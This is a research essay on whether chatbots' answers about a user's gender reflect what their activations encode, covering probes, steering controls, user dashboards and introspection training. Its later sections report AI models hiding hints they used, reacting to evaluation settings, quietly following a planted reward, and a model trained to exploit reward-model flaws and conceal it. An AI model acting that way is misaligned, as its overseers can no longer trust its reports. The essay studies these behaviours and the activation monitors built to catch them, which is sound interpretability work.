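0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

If the answers assumed a man 90% of the time and the probe read "male" 80% of the time, they would agree 74% of the time by chance. Agreement of 73% would be good evidence against this baseline.

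### Steering with random directions as a control

To steer the model, the tester pushes the activations towards "female" in one run and towards "male" in another, and records the direct and the indirect answers each time. Wu and colleagues recommend setting the strength of the push relative to the activations:

h′ = h + c · ‖h‖ · d

Here h is the vector of activations, ‖h‖ is its length, d is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and c is the strength. With this scaling, the same c changes the activations by a comparable amount in different models. In their experiments, the effect first grew with c and then shrank as the model's output deteriorated. The effect also depended heavily on the layer, so they chose the layer and strength using one set of concepts and measured the effect on another.

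Pushing the activations far enough in any direction may change the answers, so the control is to push them the same distance in directions unrelated to gender. Laubrock used 100 such directions. Half were random directions among those in which the activations vary most. The other half were computed like the gender direction, as the difference between two groups' average activations, but the groups were random halves of one class. If the gender direction were no different from these controls, it would have a 1 in 101 chance of having a larger effect than all 100.

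Pushing both ways also guards against being misled by a steering direction that may simply favour whichever answer the model already rates as more likely. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in tests on a small Gemma model, a direction built to favour correct answers did so when the correct answer was already more likely, but favoured the wrong answer when that was more likely. A tester should therefore report results separately for conversations in which "male" was the more likely answer before the push and those in which "female" was.

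If the push changes both the advice and the stated gender, both probably depend on the same representation. If it changes only the advice, something keeps gender out of the direct answer.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures here are invented. A tester has 1,000 conversations from 520 women and 480 men, none of whom disclosed their gender. The tester asks the model "What is my gender?" in each conversation, and the model refuses in 900, declining in 650 and denying in 250.

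| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Open question: any answer at all | 10% |
| Always guessing the commonest gender | 52% |
| Forced choice: correct | 62% |
| Text-only floor | 74% |
| Probe trained on another dataset | 78% |

The probe's 78% is more fairly compared with the model's forced-choice result, because the probe always gives an answer. That comparison gives a gap of 16 points. Comparing the 78% with the 10% of users who got an answer would give a gap of 68 points, but the 10% measures the model's willingness to answer and would be the same whether the model could tell every user's gender or nobody's.

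Most of those 16 points don't depend on the activations either. A word counter, which has no access to them, beats the model's forced answers by 12 points. The probe beats the word counter by 4, out of the 26 points between the floor and a perfect score:

(0.78 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.04 / 0.26 ≈ 0.15

The probe therefore recovers only about 15% of the headroom, and even that estimate is uncertain. Suppose the probe is right and the word counter wrong in 130 conversations, and the reverse is true in 90. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is then about 1 to 7 points, or 4% to 27% of the headroom.

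The 15% could also be too low, because it assumes that a perfect score is possible, and some people give no sign of their gender in a conversation. If no method could exceed 84% on this data, the probe would have recovered 4 of the 10 available points, or 40%.

These results would suggest that the activations probably contain slightly more about gender than a word counter can find, and that the model can guess somewhat better than chance when it has to choose. A sensible next step would be to give the model labelled examples. If they raised its forced-choice accuracy from 62% to 74%, its earlier errors would seem to come from a lack of practice at the task rather than a lack of access to the information.

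The floor is also relevant to the 250 denials. Its accuracy is 74%, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common gender, so these conversations as a whole contain evidence of gender. If a model answers every user with "nothing you've written gives any indication," that answer is wrong for many of them, regardless of the probe's results.

### From results to explanations

Combinations of results are more informative than any one score.

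| Probe and floor | Forced choice | Indirect answers | Steering | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe well above floor | About as good as the probe | Follow the probe | Changes the advice; the model still refuses the open question | Training against guesses, caution or a stock reply |
| Probe well above floor | Near chance, even with labelled examples | Follow the probe | Changes the advice but not the forced choice | No access |
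| Probe well above floor | Near chance | Unrelated to the probe | No more effect than random directions | No belief: the attribute is extractable but unused |
| Probe at floor | Near chance | Unrelated to the probe | No more effect than random directions | No belief: "I don't know" is probably accurate |
| Probe at floor | Better than chance | Follow the probe | Changes the advice | The model responds to clues, but the probe can't show a belief beyond the wording |
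| Probe well above floor | Reliably worse than chance | Follow the probe | Changes the advice | A reversed link between the attribute and the answer; possibly concealment |

The last pattern looks suspicious, but Laubrock found reversed answers about AI authorship, where the models had no evident reason to deceive anyone.

The first row has several possible explanations. To choose between them, the tester can compare the different forms of the question, use increasingly strong clues, and ask about harmless traits, such as whether the user has a dog.

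Running the base model on the same plain-text prompt tests whether chat training causes the gap. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies questions about cause and effect in stories, found the same mismatch between activations and yes/no answers in a base Qwen model, so chat training can't be the whole cause there. In Laubrock's results, chat training made answers about authorship worse on average but fixed several models' answers about whether negated statements were true.

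The tester should set numeric cut-offs for the table's "well above" and "near chance" in advance. *Causal Tongue-Tie* flags a mismatch using cut-offs of 0.85 for the high score and 0.60 for the low one, then varies both to see how many models stay flagged. The invented example, with a probe at 0.78 and forced choices at 0.62, would not be flagged. For user attributes, a cut-off should apply to the difference between the probe's score and the floor, since a probe could score above 0.85 from wording alone.

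### When only the model's text is available

A tester without access to a model's activations can still compare the beliefs it states with those its behavior reveals, and estimate its forced-choice preferences by asking many times with shuffled options and counting the answers. The text-only baseline still shows whether there was anything to infer, but none of these tests can establish what the model encodes.

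Paired prompts are the best substitute for steering. The tester changes one clue about the user, keeps the request the same, and compares how the advice changes with how the model's stated guess changes. It helps to repeat the test with different kinds of clues. In *It's How You Ask*, gendered wording affected the answers, but the gender of the name at the end of a message had virtually no effect. A tester who varied only names might have concluded that the model ignores gendered clues.

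*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) uses a similar comparison for beliefs about groups. It asks a model who usually performs a certain role, then, without mentioning gender, asks it to write a piece of media about a person in that role. When asked directly, the models reflected each country's gender patterns, but the characters they wrote in local languages were more often male. To test beliefs about a user, a researcher could ask "What gender do you think I am?" and request a short biography, each in a separate copy of the chat. The researcher would also need to request the biography with no prior conversation, because a model that makes most characters male would otherwise seem to have inferred something about every user.

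## What self-report is worth as a transparency tool

Asking a chatbot what it has inferred about the user is easy and can be done with any model, but the answers are often a poor guide to what the model encodes or acts on. Some people therefore want a tool that displays the model's internal representation of the user, so that nobody has to rely on the chatbot's answers. Others would rather improve the answers by asking better questions or training models to report their own internal states. One could also argue that a chatbot does nothing wrong by declining to guess someone's gender, and is at fault only if it falsely denies having inferred anything.

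### The case for a display

Someone who doesn't suspect that a chatbot has a model of its user has no reason to ask about it, whereas a dashboard displays the model from the start of the conversation. When Chen and colleagues tested their dashboard on 19 people, eight were surprised by the user model and its accuracy. One had never imagined that a chatbot would have such a model and base recommendations on it.

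A second argument is that whoever controls a chatbot can limit what it reports. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), an article from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quotes an example by the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. A car dealership's AI assistant chats with a buyer and gradually forms a firm and possibly accurate idea of how much the buyer is ready to spend. Asking the assistant for its estimate would be a bit like asking a human salesperson. Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own states could withhold the figure if the dealer had instructed it to.

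The same dealer would also have to supply the display, and would have little reason to. Zittrain therefore suggests that the public could ask or demand that operators share what their models "believe" about users, and let users correct mistakes. At a 2025 workshop that Weaver describes, participants proposed giving users access to the traits inferred about them and creating incentives for companies to open their models. Some worried that probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that a simple interface can hide the complexity of the system behind it.

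### Nineteen people with a dashboard

The user study by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence on how such a display affects users. Participants asked a version of Llama-2-Chat for help with an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with a display of their inferred age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and one with both the display and controls for changing those values.

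After six turns of conversation, the display was right 78% of the time on average for age, gender and education. (The researchers didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status.) That is well below the 94% to 98% that the probes had scored on role-played users, but it still sounds useful. It looks much weaker once one considers who took part. All 19 participants had a university degree, and at least 17 were between 18 and 34, which the dashboard counts as "adult". Eleven were women. A display that showed everyone "adult", "college and beyond" and "female" would probably have scored 86% without reading any activations:

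(19/19 + 19/19 + 11/19) / 3 ≈ 0.86

If both participants over 35 were over 64, which would make them "older adults", the score would be 82%, so the 78% is not evidence that the probes could tell these people apart. A sample with more varied ages and education would have been a fairer test.

The readings were also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%), averaged over all turns. If the probes read age and education equally well for both, their accuracy for gender must have differed by about 35 percentage points (three times the overall gap of 11.8). A tendency to read neutral messages as male, like the one in the later experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, would produce a difference in this direction. But with eight men and eleven women, a few unusual conversations could produce it too.

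A display meant to show how a chatbot treats its user should be judged by whether it matches that treatment, not by whether it describes the user accurately. One man asked what to wear without giving his gender. The dashboard showed "female", and the chatbot suggested dresses. The reading matched the advice he was getting, even though it got his gender wrong. Chen and colleagues saw this several times. A display is most useful in such cases, because the user can see why the advice is off and correct it. This man would have welcomed stereotypical suggestions for men rather than neutral advice.

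The study didn't measure how often the reading matched the advice, so we don't know how typical the example of the dresses is. People who can see a bar labelled "female" may also find femininity in advice they would otherwise have thought neutral. Researchers could measure the match by asking judges who haven't seen the display to guess, from the chatbot's answers alone, how it had read each user.

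Participants probably learned more from the controls than from the readings. Nearly half of them found biased answers. When one participant who wanted a ten-day trip to the Maldives set socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another woman also got better answers this way, and said she was sad to have to misstate her gender to get them.

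But users could find much of this without an instrument, by opening a new chat and stating a different gender or income. In the later mediation analysis, stating an attribute had the same effect on the answers as steering. The controls add convenience, and five participants said without being asked that they preferred them to writing long prompts. The controls also don't act on quite the same thing that the display reads, since the best probes for reading an attribute were not the best for changing the chatbot's behaviour. On 30 questions about gender, steering with the reading probes changed the answers as intended 80% of the time, compared with 93% for the control probes.

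Participants liked the dashboard. On a seven-point scale, they rated their desire to see the user model at 6.11 on average and their desire to use the controls at 6.00. Most were students or researchers, many with a background in science or technology, so other users might be less enthusiastic. Five said it was uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy. People with these reactions could still want the display. One participant preferred being able to see and correct the user model to having it hidden.

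### Training models to report on themselves

Better questions can improve self-report without changing the model. Some models that give no useful answer to "What is my gender?" will answer a question about "this user", and Gemini 3.1 Pro readily estimated a user's income when asked. But ordinary users don't know which wording works for which model, and a list of options can lead a model to make a guess it would not otherwise have made. Training could make models give useful answers to plainly worded questions.

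The most encouraging result comes from *Self-Interpretability* (2025). Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 invented agents, each with randomly generated weights for the attributes of the options. They then asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't work them out from the question or common sense.

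The weights the models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the agents, tested them on the other 50, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Squaring these correlations shows that the reports captured about a quarter of the variation in the weights before training and a little over half after it.

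The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other. This test is closer to the situation with user models, but the result is harder to interpret because a model's own preferences may be fairly conventional, in which case a good guess about what most buyers care about would look like self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of claims about introspection, call the study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind.

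Other work trains models to describe habits instead of individual choices. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) teaches models to report behaviours they picked up in fine-tuning, and its method generalises much more broadly to new behaviours than the earlier method it builds on. A model that treats every user as a woman would be an obvious test case. The paper leaves open whether its models introspect in the strict sense of drawing on facts about themselves that their training data doesn't contain.

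Some apparent self-knowledge needs no special training and may be shallow. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to begin its reply to each of 500 prompts with a randomly chosen word. The model then got better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although it had never seen that question in training. The paper suggests that the model learned to associate each prompt with a word and gave that word when asked about the prompt. Such a report can be accurate without the model examining anything inside itself.

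In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make decisions well long before they could report on them faithfully, and the ability to report then appeared quite suddenly. If self-reports about users develop in the same way, a model could use a person's gender competently for a long stretch of training before it could report doing so. A test during that stretch would wrongly suggest that training doesn't improve self-report.

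For a user, the most important requirement for a self-report is *grounding*, a term Zou and colleagues take from Lindsey. It means that the report would have been different if the internal state had been different. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires much the same causal link and allows the model to reach its report by reasoning. Lindsey is stricter and rules out reports that a model infers only by reading its own outputs. That extra condition matters more for deciding whether models are self-aware than for telling a user why the chatbot suggested a dress, as long as the answer depends on what actually led to the suggestion.

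A guess that the chatbot formed only when asked would not meet this requirement, even if it was sensible. This limits how one could train models to report what they assume about users. Rewarding a model for naming each user's actual gender, the obvious method, would make it better at guessing about people, but it could still misreport the assumption behind its advice. A better target would be the revealed belief, which Choi and colleagues used for their decoders. The model would then have to learn to answer "I assumed you were a woman" when its other answers had assumed so, even if the user is a man. Measuring revealed beliefs was difficult even for gender, so good training examples would be scarce.

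### Declining without denying

Someone who thinks chatbots shouldn't guess people's gender at all would want neither a display nor a more talkative model. Wrong guesses can hurt. The man who was offered dresses pointed out that a chatbot's mistake could reinforce the teasing of someone whose friends already call him feminine, and a woman in the same study was "a little offended" at not feeling understood. Even a correct guess can be unwelcome if the user hadn't meant to reveal anything. On this view, "I'd rather not guess" is a considerate reply, and a test shouldn't count it as a failure of transparency.

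But a policy of declining to guess restricts only what the chatbot says, not what it does. If the man had asked the chatbot what his gender was and it had politely declined to answer, he would still have been looking at a list of dresses, with less idea of why. Declining is easiest to defend when the advice doesn't depend on the guess either, which seems to have been roughly true of the salary advice from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.

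The reasons for letting a model decline to guess also don't justify denying that it has any information. "I have no information about that" is false if the user has given clues over six turns, and it discourages them from looking further. Replacing the denial with an admission such as "I don't guess people's gender, but things you mention may affect my advice" would tell any particular user very little, because it is true in almost every conversation. A model also shouldn't claim inferences it hasn't made. If the user has only asked what to know before a cruise, "I can't tell" is a correct answer about their gender.

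A more helpful reply would name the clue and leave the gender out: "I suggested dresses because you talked about clothing design. What do you like to wear?" The user learns what shaped the advice and can correct it. But models find it harder to explain correctly what caused an earlier answer than to guess something about the user. When Kantharuban and colleagues asked models whether race had influenced their recommendations, the models almost always denied it if the user had given only indirect clues. For chatbots to decline honestly, their self-reports therefore need to improve, and training might achieve this.

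### Errors on both sides

Replacing self-report with an instrument exchanges one set of errors for another, and the errors look different to the person who meets them.

| Source of information | Characteristic error | How the error looks to a user |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The model declines or denies whatever it has inferred | A refusal is plainly not an answer, but a denial looks like one |
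| Question about the cause of some advice | The model overlooks a clue that changed the advice | Like an ordinary explanation |
| Display based on probes | The probe starts from a default such as "male", or reacts to wording that the model doesn't use | Like a measurement, with a percentage beside it |
| Description of activations in words | The description invents details or leaves out something important | Like a fluent and specific account |

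Nobody mistakes a refusal for a measurement, which is an advantage over the dashboard. The dashboard presents a percentage as the chatbot's confidence, although a probe's output can be high even for a message that contains no clue about the user. Chen and colleagues defend imprecise instruments by comparing them to early fuel gauges, which swung wildly as the car moved but still showed whether any fuel was left. The comparison works if the errors average out, but a male default skews them in one direction, which makes the readings less useful.

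Tools that put activations into words avoid some of these problems because they don't force every user into a few categories, but their errors are harder to check. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the developers can't directly check whether a description is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an activation was harder to rebuild from its description after they removed true claims than after they removed false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

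The same researchers used the tool to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each reply and flagged the reply if the tool's description of the model's activations at any of those tokens mentioned a test. On 7 of 16 evaluations, the tool flagged more than 5% of replies even though the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the tool flagged fewer replies than the number in which Opus openly wrote that it suspected a test. The 50 tokens mostly missed the sentence that stated the suspicion, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it.

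Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 3, nevertheless argues that improving and deploying monitors that read activations has become more urgent, because more of the models' thinking may happen without appearing in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As written reasoning becomes less informative, an imperfect reading of the activations becomes more valuable, even if it is no more accurate than before.

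Errors also matter less in a monitor than in a display for users, because a monitor scans many conversations and people can investigate the ones it flags, using the transcript and other methods. A user who reads one sentence about what the chatbot assumes has no comparable way to check it. They can tell whether it has their gender right, for example, but not whether the chatbot used that information. For now, this makes a stronger case for instruments that developers use than for a display that users are supposed to believe. Users of closed models would also depend on the company to run the instrument and report its readings honestly.

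### From gender to reasons and aims

A chatbot's account of its reasons or aims may well be unreliable, but experiments on its answers about a user's gender are weak evidence of this, because demographic traits differ from reasons and aims in several ways.

The most important difference is training. At least one developer has trained a model not to guess at people's traits, and similar training or stock replies probably explain much of other models' silence about gender. Such a refusal is evidence about a rule for one sensitive subject, so we can learn little from it about how the model will explain why it chose one solution to a programming problem over another.

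Gender is also unusually easy to study because it has a few common values, users can report it, and researchers can plant or remove clues. A model can usually answer a question about the user's gender by rereading the conversation, but if it is asked why it gave an earlier answer, the reason may not appear anywhere in the text. So the gender experiments probably make models look more unwilling to report on themselves, and less often unable to, than they are in general.

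Language models can fail to report what influenced their answers even when no obvious rule requires silence. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the right answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. The review compares this to experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), whose participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

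A model can omit information that nobody would train it to keep private, as Opus 4.6 did on an arithmetic problem in Anthropic's audit. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a separate method that traces which features influenced the output supported this. Words about deception appeared in the descriptions only at the answer itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that the model noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive.

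In another test, a user asked for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers altered its activations so that "reward" became "penalty", it gave odd numbers more often, so the reward very likely influenced its choices. Nobody asked Opus to explain itself, so these are omissions rather than denials. A fair comparison with "What is my gender?" would include asking "Why did you choose that number?"

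Trained denial also occurs outside demographics. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) looks for it in 115 models and argues that models have some real access to their own states, so researchers can study whether training distorts what they report. The silence about gender is a useful precedent because it shows that a refusal needn't reflect what a model encodes. Researchers can establish that a conversation contained evidence of the user's gender and that the model's advice followed it, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model's denial of consciousness is true.

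Researchers face the same difficulty with a model's aims, and they get around it by training a model to have a known aim. In the audit experiments, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide this. AI agents using the description tool could identify this aim without seeing the training data, which agents couldn't do reliably with earlier tools. The result depended on where in the network the tool read the activations. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle mentioned reward models. Descriptions from two thirds of the way through mentioned several of the model's odd habits but not the aim that connected them.
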